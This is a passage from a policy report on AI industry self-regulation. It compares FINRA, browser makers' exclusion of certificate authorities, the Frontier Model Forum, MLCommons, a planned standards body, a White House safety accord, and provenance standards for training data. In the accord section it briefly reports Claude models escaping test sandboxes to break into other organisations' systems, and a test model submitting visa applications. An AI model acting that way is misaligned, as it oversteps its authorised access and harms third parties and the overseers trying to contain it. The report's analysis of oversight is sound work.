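| **People suspended** | 375 | 386 | 328 | 257 | 354 | 235 |

FINRA expelled 20 firms in six years, or about one member in a thousand each year. The low rate could mean that the threat of expulsion deters misconduct or that FINRA is reluctant to expel firms. It barred 1,289 people over the same period. Barring a person removes the wrongdoer but lets the firm keep serving its customers. An AI consortium could try barring an executive who hid training data from an auditor, though the executive could find work at a company outside the consortium much more easily than a barred stockbroker can find work at a firm outside FINRA.

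FINRA's fines came to $74.2 million in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. A body that keeps the fines it imposes has a reason to impose too many, so FINRA budgets as if there will be none and does not base staff pay on them. It can use the money only for certain purposes, such as new technology and investor education.

FINRA's fines depend on the threat of exclusion. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Fiero v. FINRA*, that FINRA could not sue to collect them. Brokers have to pay to stay in business, but those leaving the industry have much less reason to.

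### How much power a private body may hold

Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, has argued for years that FINRA has too much power for a private organisation. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the dispute to a complaint that FINRA filed in 2019. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money. It ordered that the firm be permanently excluded, pay more than $2.3 million in restitution and stop the misconduct. While Alpine was appealing, FINRA concluded that the firm had committed more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop. In April 2023 it began a faster procedure to expel Alpine.

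Alpine's argument rests partly on the private nondelegation doctrine, a constitutional principle that bars Congress from giving government power to a private body unless public officials keep control of how the body uses it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (November 2024), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit held that Alpine was likely to succeed on one narrow point, and barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An expelled broker has to close its business at once. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because a later SEC ruling could not undo the damage.

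The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal on 2 June 2025. On the same day, FINRA proposed giving firms more time to seek SEC review before certain sanctions take effect, as Cahill's *Supreme Court Declines to Review Alpine Securities Challenge* (2025) describes. In April 2026, District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's case. Howell held that FINRA is a private body and answers to the SEC, but found that the district court lacked jurisdiction over a claim about the right to a jury.

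Alpine plans to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. In the article, Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer who represents brokers in similar cases, calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because the SEC reviews a record that FINRA compiled. This is a reasonable worry for AI too, if the government has no inspectors of its own.

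Other challenges to FINRA continue. In July 2026, in a separate case before the D.C. Circuit, the Washington Legal Foundation argued that FINRA is a government agency and that the government must therefore appoint its hearing officers. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled that FINRA could discipline a firm's owner even though the owner had never registered. The court also raised doubts about cases that regulators decide without a jury, as InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026) reports.

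Courts are divided over a similar body in horseracing. A 2020 federal law lets a private authority propose doping and safety rules and help enforce them, with oversight from the Federal Trade Commission. The Sixth Circuit upheld the arrangement in 2025. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that giving enforcement power to a private corporation was unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026).

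Both courts were reconsidering the law after a 2025 Supreme Court decision about telephone subsidies. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), that decision allows private bodies to advise as long as federal officials have the power to decide. Petitioners have now asked the Supreme Court to review the horseracing law, and the Department of Justice responded in August with its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026).

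An AI body with legal power to exclude a developer would therefore be less open to legal challenge if a government official had to approve each exclusion before it took effect. Approval could be slow, though. The dispute between FINRA and Alpine was still in court seven years after the first complaint, and an AI company may replace a model within months. The body would probably need the power to suspend a model temporarily, with an official review within days.

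These constitutional limits apply to power that comes from the government. The card brands act under private contracts, so the nondelegation doctrine does not restrict them. Competitors who agree to exclude another company may instead face antitrust claims.

### Web security

A bank's website sends each visitor's browser a certificate, a digital file confirming that the visitor has reached the right web address. A company called a certificate authority issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. A criminal with a false certificate could impersonate the bank, so browser makers keep lists of approved authorities, and their browsers show a warning when a site's certificate comes from anyone else.

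Certificate issuers and browser makers write common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, which they founded in 2005. A new rule needs two-thirds of the votes cast by issuers and a majority of those cast by browser makers, so either group can block it. Each issuer hires an outside auditor every year and gives the auditor's report to the browser makers. Issuers also record their certificates in public logs, which anyone can search for mistakes and are hard to alter unnoticed.

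The forum cannot exclude an issuer. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft each decide which issuers to accept, and they can set stricter rules than the forum's. In 2019 issuers voted down a proposal to limit certificates to about 13 months. Apple then announced that its browser would reject longer ones issued from September 2020, and the issuers had to comply.

Symantec, one of the largest issuers, came under scrutiny in January 2017 after Andrew Ayer, a security researcher, searched the public logs and found suspicious certificates from its systems. Some were for web addresses whose owners had never requested certificates. Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates* describes how a post about the certificates on a public forum drew wider attention. gHacks' *Google* quotes Google's complaint that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates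 "without the appropriate or necessary oversight".

Google could not remove Symantec overnight because many websites relied on Symantec's certificates. In March 2017 it proposed what Böck (2017), in *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*, called "very severe steps". After months of public debate, it settled on a gentler timetable at the end of July, which *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (Google, 2017) set out that September. Google's Chrome browser would stop accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018. Google acknowledged on a public forum that this was much later than the August 2017 date it had first proposed.

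Chrome also rejected certificates that Symantec's old systems issued after 1 December 2017, according to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, and it stopped accepting the rest in October 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate division to a competitor, DigiCert, as The SSL Store's *Official* (2017) notes.

Browsers stopped accepting new certificates from Entrust, another issuer, after a long series of smaller failures. In June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, drawing on publicly disclosed incident reports. Chrome stopped accepting certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024. Apple's and Mozilla's cut-off dates fell later that month, according to Entrust's competitor DigiCert. In January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to Sectigo, another competitor.

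Google made its later exclusion of Entrust much easier on customers than its exclusion of Symantec. Many Symantec customers had to replace working certificates early, and Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned that their sites would stop working if they did not. Entrust's existing certificates stayed valid until they expired, so its customers could wait until renewal to switch issuers. A browser maker will find it easier to carry out a threat to exclude an issuer if doing so does not break the websites of the issuer's customers.

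An outsider found problems at Symantec that years of audits had failed to stop. An annual auditor checks a sample of an issuer's work, while anyone can search the logs. AI companies could not publish their training data this way, because much of it is private or commercially valuable, so an AI consortium would depend more on its auditors.

Harsh penalties can also discourage companies from admitting mistakes, as the chief executive of CardSystems complained. Google criticized Entrust largely for its poor response to incidents, so an issuer that reports an error and fixes it has less to fear, and the public logs make hiding an error risky.

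Browser makers face little check on their power. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it was excluding competitors in both cases. It published its reasons, and other browser makers reached similar conclusions, which makes a selfish motive less likely. Still, Entrust had no body comparable to the SEC, to which stockbrokers can appeal.

### Who could exclude an AI company?

The threat of exclusion deters a company only if somebody is willing to carry it out. In the earlier example, a company gained 2 units by cutting corners. Suppose that it would lose 40 units if excluded and that the auditor catches half of all breaches. To deter it, the consortium must exclude more than one in ten of the offenders it catches, because at one in ten the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 40 = 2 units, the same as the gain. The share it actually excludes could be close to zero if the other members need the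 offender's fees or customers cannot manage without its product.

The large cloud companies are the closest match to browser makers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out computers that many developers use to train and run their models, and they sell access to those models through online catalogues. They could refuse to list a new model whose developer had failed an audit, but leave earlier versions available so that customers' software kept working. This would copy how browser makers treated Entrust, and it would suit a breach of the data rules but not a dangerous model, which customers might need to stop using at once.

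However, the cloud companies have serious conflicts of interest. Google develops its own leading models, Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done the same with OpenAI. If a cloud company excluded a developer it had invested in, it would lose revenue and reduce the value of its investment, while excluding any other developer might look like an attack on a competitor. Google and Meta also have their own data centres, so they could keep training and running models even if other companies refused to host them.

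Large customers have fewer conflicts of interest. A bank, hospital group or government department could write the consortium's standard into its contracts without waiting for anyone else, as the card brands did with PCI DSS. Its bargaining power would depend on how easily it could switch to another developer. It would care most about its own data. A bank might insist on proof that nobody trains a model on its documents, but show little interest in whether the developer trains on conversations that members of the public had asked to keep out.

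An insurer would care about any failure that could lead to a claim. Unlike INPO's members, AI developers can generally operate without liability cover, and the richest could pay most claims themselves. Insurers would therefore have much less influence unless the law or large customers required cover. They would also struggle to price it, since they have few past claims to learn from.

Only a government could make membership compulsory for every developer in its territory. To follow the FINRA model, it would need an agency to approve the consortium's rules, examine its work and review exclusions, staffed by people who understand frontier AI well enough to disagree with the consortium. Governments could start sooner as customers, by buying AI only from companies that had passed an audit. Government buyers and other large customers are probably the best place to begin, because they can act without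 a new regulator and usually have less to lose from rejecting a supplier.

A stockbroker who loses the right to trade can no longer cheat customers by trading, and a certificate that browsers reject is not much use to a criminal. But an AI company that nobody would buy from could still keep its most capable model, train it further and use it for its own work. If the company had already released the model for anyone to download, other people could keep using it too. Stopping any of this would take a law that covered training and internal use as well as sales.

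## The industry bodies AI companies have formed or are planning

AI companies already use joint bodies to share warnings about threats and help design public safety tests. None of these bodies audits how its members train their models, and none can shut a member out of the market. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that might do some of this. Under the White House accord, each company is to hire its own auditor, with no joint body to compare the results.

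### The Frontier Model Forum and MLCommons

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest thing the leading AI developers have to a trade association for safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members fund it, and it publishes voluntary guidance on topics such as testing for dangerous capabilities.

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to tell one another about attempts to attack or steal models, new model abilities that could do serious damage if misused, and flaws such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

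Companies have fairly good reasons to keep this promise without an auditor. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so a member that shares one can expect useful warnings in return, and sharing it reveals little that would help a rival win customers. But a company with embarrassing news, such as that its model has broken into somebody else's computers, may prefer to tell its rivals late or not at all. No outside auditor checks whether members have shared everything they should, and the forum has announced no penalty for holding back. The forum's progress update of February 2026 cannot replace an outside audit, because the forum depends on the same companies for its information and its budget.

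MLCommons is a much broader consortium of more than 100 companies, universities and other organisations, including Google, Nvidia and Intel. It first became known for its tests of computing speed. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a behavioural test that measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, as judged by software. The test covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and breaches of privacy. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts and keeps half of them secret so that developers cannot train their models to pass.

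The grade depends mostly on how the chatbot compares with a reference system built from smaller open models. A "good" chatbot gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many harmful answers as the reference, and a "very good" one gives fewer than half as many. If the reference gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, a chatbot that gives them to 0.8% is "very good", and one that gives them to 5% is "fair". The top grade requires fewer than one harmful answer in 1,000, regardless of the reference's rate.

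MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark is closer to an audit than anything the Frontier Model Forum does, because the developer neither sets the questions nor marks the answers. MLCommons also has an assurance programme for the benchmark. But the original AILuminate test covers only answers to single prompts. It provides little evidence about how a model behaves when it works on its own for hours, and almost none about what the developer trained it on. A poor grade may embarrass a company, but MLCommons cannot stop it from releasing the model.

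Another body, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, was proposed in August 2026 with deadlines for reporting. An auditor can check a deadline more easily than a general promise to share, because that only requires comparing two dates. Deciding when the reporting period begins is harder. Suppose an engineer notices strange log entries on a Monday, a manager confirms on Thursday that a model entered an outside computer, and the company's lawyers agree two weeks later that this counts as an incident. The company could defend any of the three dates. A strict rule would start the period on the Monday, but the auditor would have to read internal messages to find out what the engineer knew.

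The table compares the two established bodies with the White House accord and the new body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively plan to call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

| | Members | What is in writing | Outside checks | If a member fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frontier Model Forum** | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Agreement to share safety information | None | No announced penalty |
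| **MLCommons** | More than 100 organisations | AILuminate test and grading scale | MLCommons tests the models | A poor grade |
| **Standards Authority for Frontier AI** | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Press reports of its intended rules | Would certify outside auditors | Not yet set out |
| **White House accord** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Four commitments and a timetable | Each company hires its own auditor | No penalty |

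Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI both belong to the forum and signed the accord. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the forum but did not sign the accord. Their cloud businesses could refuse to host a developer that had failed an audit.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In July 2026 he published an essay proposing an American body, modelled on FINRA, that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. In a passage quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that the body would need "substantial" funding, mostly from industry, to hire leading experts and pay for large amounts of computing power.

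The companies have confirmed very little. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal. Most of the other details come from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports, citing these sources, that the talks were already under way when Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. The planners' working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive and hopes to launch the body by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. Stan (2026) cites other press accounts in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports*, adding that the body's rules would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of external auditors.

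Certifying auditors may be the most useful of these at first. It does not require the companies to agree on what a safe model looks like, and it would make audits of different companies easier to compare. Testing before release is harder to arrange because the body would have to decide which results are bad enough to delay a model, even when the model belongs to a founding member. Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers have not been set out.

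The three companies originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, again according to unnamed sources. The companies then went ahead without the government.

Their version therefore lacks FINRA's compulsory membership and federal supervision. A developer could refuse to join the Standards Authority, or leave after a bad audit, and no official could make the body tighten a weak rule. This gives the companies some freedom, because the body would be less exposed to constitutional challenges and could change its rules without waiting for agency approval.

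Meta may not join, since Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. About two weeks after Gold reported this in mid-September, Zuckerberg signed the White House accord alongside the three companies planning the body. The two positions are compatible, because the accord lets each company choose its own auditor and gives no outside organisation power over the company. If Meta stayed out, members would pay for audits while a major competitor did not.

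Smaller developers have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who is writing them. Cohere competes with all three companies, so it has an interest in weakening their plan. But the worry is reasonable, because three very rich companies could easily agree on tests that a smaller rival cannot afford.

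Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg has also criticised it. A private body run by three American companies may not satisfy foreign governments either. On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, which such a body would not provide.

The government's attitude may have softened since the draft order failed. In October, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may permit industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model well from his time as chair of the SEC, which supervises FINRA. But the White House task force he leads, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four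 officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its permission might reassure companies nervous about cooperating, but it could not compel any company to join.

### The accord's four commitments

President Trump and six executives signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The document's title refers to "super intelligence", which is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

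Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agrees to set up four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. **Internal controls.** The company keeps watch on what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both in training and once they are in use. The dangers it looks for include cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
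2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls and monitoring work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** Somebody independent assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

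The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

A company's test of a model's hacking skills illustrates how the layers might work. The test should take place in a sealed environment, but someone might connect it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems. Under the first layer, an alarm should sound when the model makes an outside connection. Under the second, the internal team might discover that nobody had read the alarm log for three weeks. The external auditor might open a connection without warning the staff, to see how long they take to notice. The board committee would then read the auditor's report and ask who was responsible for the repair.

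Such an audit would be worth having, but the accord treats alignment as something for the company to monitor and has the auditor assess that monitoring. Effective monitoring does not make the model any less inclined to misbehave. The certification of chemical companies had much the same weakness. A thorough auditor could also test the model directly, but the accord does not require a company to hire a thorough one.

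The design resembles financial oversight at large American companies, where managers keep internal controls over the accounts, an outside firm audits them, and a committee of independent directors oversees the work. But the accord has no equivalent of the American public body that inspects listed companies' auditors, or of the US law under which executives can go to prison for knowingly certifying false figures.

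### What the companies must do by January

The accord originally had no dates. After the task force met the six companies on 3 December, the White House published a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*.

| By | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
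| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance with the accord |

The companies must also draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The promise about the board committee is weaker than the others because each company will only "aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

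The timetable sets no date by which an auditor must finish its work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, show the auditor a few documents over the following year and still meet every deadline. Its board committee could meet in January with no external findings to read. Companies also have only four weeks to choose an auditor for work that few firms have done before, so they may well turn to firms they already employ for something else.

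Because the minimum standards are internal, each company will write its own. One company's standard might require staff to investigate every unexplained outside connection within a day, while another's might require only a monthly review. Both could receive a clean report, but the second company would get one more easily. The regular meetings between signatories could produce a common standard, but the timetable does not include one.

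The task force will follow the companies' progress. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force starts work* that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are to run a working group on the accord, and that Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force's leaders warned companies that they would not accept late reports, weak fixes or "a failure to take responsibility".

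It is not clear what they would do about it. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October. It adopted a charter giving it 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last of the accord's deadlines, so the officials will probably have to reach their conclusions before any of the new auditors reports anything substantial.

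### Is a voluntary promise worth having?

The best argument for the accord is that it is already in place. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump opposes federal legislation on AI and Congress is at an impasse. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that technological change had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier report from a House task force. The companies, by contrast, set deadlines just over two months after signing the accord. If the audits go ahead, lawmakers will at least learn what an auditor can find out and how much an audit costs.

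Zuckerberg presented the accord as "a start", with more to follow from the companies. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but warns that other questions remain unanswered.

The accord also has signatories who disagree about how dangerous AI is. In mid-September Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Huang said that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". Both signed two weeks later, as did Amodei, who had just called for a slowdown. Getting all three to sign is an achievement, though it was probably only possible because the commitments are mild.

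The board committee could make a real difference inside a company. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before a hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Under the accord, an internal team could take such concerns to independent directors. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore a serious written warning, which gives directors a personal reason to act, although such suits are hard to win. But written warnings do not always work, as INPO found at Peach Bottom.

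Critics focus on the lack of consequences. The White House announced no mechanism for enforcing the agreement, which Trump called "morally binding". Asked about misuse, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA could deal with it. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for misleading the public. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers.

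Lawsuits could supply some of the missing penalty. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A company that expects to be sued has a reason to find its own faults early. The threat of a lawsuit works best when somebody suffers an obvious loss and can show who caused it. Users whose private conversations ended up in the training data will usually never know, so it protects them much less.

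The other possible penalty is damage to a company's reputation, but that depends on people hearing about failures. The accord's four commitments have auditors report to the board committee but do not require the company to publish anything. Customers cannot avoid a company because of a bad audit they never see, so a confidential report to the board may carry no penalty. Promising to publish even a one-page summary of each audit, including the auditor's main criticisms, would probably do more than another layer of internal checks.

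Desai (2026), an auditor, objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the same firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the biggest risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties, and reports that state what they left out. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that rules would stop careless firms from undercutting those that do the work properly.

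Both writers make a living from audits and would gain from rules that favoured established firms, but their argument is sound. A careful audit costs more and finds more faults, so a company that can choose its auditor has reason to prefer a careless one. Competition between auditors could then make audits worse.

The Standards Authority could help by certifying auditors, if the six signatories agreed to use only those it approved. But the companies have to hire their auditors by 31 December, and the Authority may not open until early 2027. In that case, its first certificates would come too late to affect the companies' choices, unless they agreed to replace any auditor who failed to qualify.

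Three bills, known as FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI, would make the government, rather than the companies, responsible for oversight. They look unlikely to pass while the president opposes legislation and Congress cannot agree.

The accord's four commitments and the reported plans for the Standards Authority concentrate on what models can do, how they behave and who checks the safeguards. Neither deals with how companies handle training data. A company could hire an excellent auditor, meet every deadline and publish all its results, and still train on the conversations of users who had opted out.

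## Keeping training-data records that an auditor can check

A company that promises to exclude opted-out conversations from training needs records to show that it did. The records have to cover the whole period from collecting the data to training the model. The company can rarely rebuild them afterwards, because by then its engineers have merged, cleaned and reformatted the data several times. Consortium members also need to keep roughly the same records, or auditors will spend much of each visit learning how one company organizes its own.

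### From collection to the training run

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to give better cooking advice. It buys 10 million posts from a recipe forum and adds 1 million conversations that people had with the chatbot. The table uses this batch as an example.

| Step | What the company records | Records left |
|---|---|---|
| **Collection** | Seller, contract, licence, dates, how the seller gathered the posts | 11,000,000 |
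| **Opt-outs** | Date of the opt-out list, and the 80,000 conversations it took out | 10,920,000 |
| **Personal data** | Name, version and settings of the masking tool, and 20,000 records too sensitive to keep | 10,900,000 |
| **Filtering** | Each rule, and how many of the 2.4 million duplicates and adverts it removed | 8,500,000 |
| **Test questions** | Which tests it searched for, the matching rule, and 1,500 matches | 8,498,500 |
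| **Later deletions** | Date of each request, and 500 records removed | 8,498,000 |
| **Training** | Which model read which files, in what order and how many times | 8,498,000 |

An auditor can begin by comparing the number of records the training run read with the number it should have read. If the run read 8.6 million different records from this batch, the extra 102,000 need an explanation. They might include the 80,000 opted-out conversations, if a program read an old copy of the file.

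Licensing problems arise when data is collected. A forum may not own the posts it sells, and a licence for the whole collection may conflict with the terms on individual posts. *TEDI* (2025), a checklist for judging dataset documentation, has separate items for whether a dataset complies with its sources' licences and whether the licences of individual records permit AI training. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to read both the dataset licences and the contracts with suppliers.

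Data copied from websites is even harder to document. The AI Alliance's *Dataset Specification*, a set of rules for an open catalogue of datasets, restricts such data for now because it often has mixed origins and licences. Leading developers rely heavily on web data, so an honest record would sometimes have to list the licence as unknown, which an auditor should prefer to a confident guess.

The chatbot conversations need the most detailed records. For each one, the company should keep a code for the account, the date, and whether an opt-out was in force on the day it froze the dataset. It also has to track any data it derives from the conversations. If another model rewrites 50,000 of them as questions and answers, searching the new dataset for the original sentences may find nothing. The AI Alliance requires every derived dataset to have its own identifier and to list all the datasets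 it came from. To let an auditor check an opt-out promise, the company would have to trace individual conversations in the same way.

Filtering is easier to check, provided the company keeps a sample of the records it removed. The auditor can run the same version of the filter on the sample and see whether it rejects those records again.

Developers also have to remove from the training data any questions that they or others will use to test the model. A model that has seen the answers can score well from memory. One simple method is to delete any record that shares a run of, say, 13 words with a test question, but this misses paraphrases and translations. Auditors who keep their questions secret cannot give them to developers, so they would have to search the training data themselves.

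If a deletion request arrives after training, the company can remove the conversation from its files, but the model has already learned from it. The record should therefore show when the request arrived, which datasets held the conversation and which models had already been trained on it. Otherwise, the company cannot know which models the request affects.

Finally, the company has to link the data to a model. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors compare a company's list of models with its logs of training jobs to find any models missing from the list. A consortium could check data the same way, because a training program reads a known amount of text. For example, a run of 500,000 steps with 4 million tokens (word fragments) per step reads 2 trillion tokens. If the company's list of datasets, counting repeats, adds up to only 1.9 trillion, the list is missing 100 billion.

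### The Data & Trust Alliance's fields

The Data & Trust Alliance, a non-profit consortium of large companies, has already written a standard form for describing a dataset. Experts from 19 companies, including IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, worked on it, according to Help Net Security's *Cross-industry standards for data provenance in AI* (2024). They published drafts in November 2023, tested them with more than 50 organisations and cut the original eight categories to three. Version 1.0.0 followed in July 2024.

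| Standard | Field | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| **Source** | Standards version | Which edition of the form the supplier used |
| | Title and description | What the dataset is |
| | Unique identifier | A code that no other dataset has |
| | Metadata location | Where to find the completed form |
| | Issuer | The legal entity responsible for the dataset |
| **Provenance** | Source metadata | The forms for any datasets it came from |
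| | Original source | Where the data came from, if not from the issuer |
| | Origin geography | Where somebody first collected the data |
| | Issue dates | When this version and the previous one came out |
| | Generation dates | The period the data covers |
| | Method | How somebody collected, generated or compiled it |
| | Format | The type of data or file |
| **Use** | Confidentiality | Known types of sensitive data, such as health records |
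| | Consent documents | Where to find the agreements |
| | Privacy tools | Techniques that protect personal information |
| | Processing geography | Where others may or may not process the data |
| | Storage geography | Where others may or may not store it |
| | Licence | The terms of use |
| | Intended use | What the data is for |
| | Proprietary material | Any copyright, patents or trademarks |

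The wording of a field affects whether anybody can check it. A draft that IBM tested asked whether the supplier had anonymised the data, but an accurate answer depends on legal definitions that many engineers do not know. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) recommended asking for the name of the privacy tool instead. An auditor can look up the tool and try it on a sample, which is much easier than deciding whether the data count as "anonymised". Version 1.0.0 became more specific about privacy tools, as Garrepy notes in *Data & Trust Alliance Releases v1.0.0 of Data Provenance Standards*.

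The best evidence that the form is useful also comes from IBM, which helped write it. IBM's chief privacy officer, Montgomery (2024), reports in *How IBM is gaining operational efficiency through enhanced data provenance transparency* that the average time IBM took to approve a dataset fell by 58% for data from other companies and 62% for its own over eight months of testing. IBM changed other technology and procedures during the same months, so the form accounts for only part of the improvement. The figures also don't measure whether suppliers filled in the form truthfully, and a misleading form could be approved just as quickly if it was complete.

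As Garrepy points out, the standards apply to whole datasets. This is a serious limitation for an AI consortium. One form could cover all 1 million chatbot conversations, with a link to the terms of service under "consent documents". The form would look the same whether or not the dataset still included the 80,000 opted-out conversations.

A developer that trains on many datasets would also have many forms. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), an audit of dataset licences, proposes combining them in a "Data Provenance Card", a searchable bibliography with links to each dataset's own documentation. An auditor could then list every dataset that lacks a consent document without reading each form. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (2024) would add a log of who edited each entry, so an auditor could see who changed a licence from "unknown" to "permitted" the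 week before an audit.

### The slow route to a formal standard

In March 2025 the alliance took its work to OASIS, an organisation that develops open technical standards. OASIS (2025) announced a committee backed by Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat. The alliance's policy director, Kristina Podnar, said the existing version was "about 80% there", as Cybersecurity Dive reported. The committee planned to meet for the first time on 8 April 2025 and publish its standards by late 2025, according to OASIS's *Technical Committee Charter*.

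The committee's first draft did not reach public comment until May 2026, with replies due by 12 June, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). Six of the eight voting members had approved it. The thread that begins with Bobbitt's *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (2026) shows that three of the six worked for Cisco, two for Blue Street Data and one for IBM.

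None of the six companies that signed the White House accord helped propose the committee. The standard may therefore suit a bank that buys data better than a developer that copies much of the web. The charter's goal is more detail than version 1.0.0, with labels for individual tables and columns. But a single column could hold the text of every conversation, including those that users had opted out.

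An AI consortium could require the version 1.0.0 fields now, without waiting for OASIS to finish, and add its own fields for opt-outs, test questions and training runs. Members would then not have to describe the same dataset differently for two bodies.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the data used to train each model. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template that sets out what the summary must contain.

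The first part identifies the developer and the model and gives the size of the training data within very wide bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The second part covers the sources, including public datasets, private datasets, websites, users' data and text that other models generated. A large developer must name the top 10% of the web domains it used, ranked by how much content it took from each. The third part describes how the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

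| | Data & Trust Alliance form | European template |
|---|---|---|
| **Covers** | One dataset | Everything one model learned from |
| **Main readers** | Companies that buy or use the dataset | The public, including copyright holders |
| **Licences** | The licence for that dataset | Whether the developer has licensed data from rights holders |
| **Users' conversations** | Where to find the consent documents | Whether the developer used them, and from which services |
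| **Force** | Voluntary | Legal duty, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

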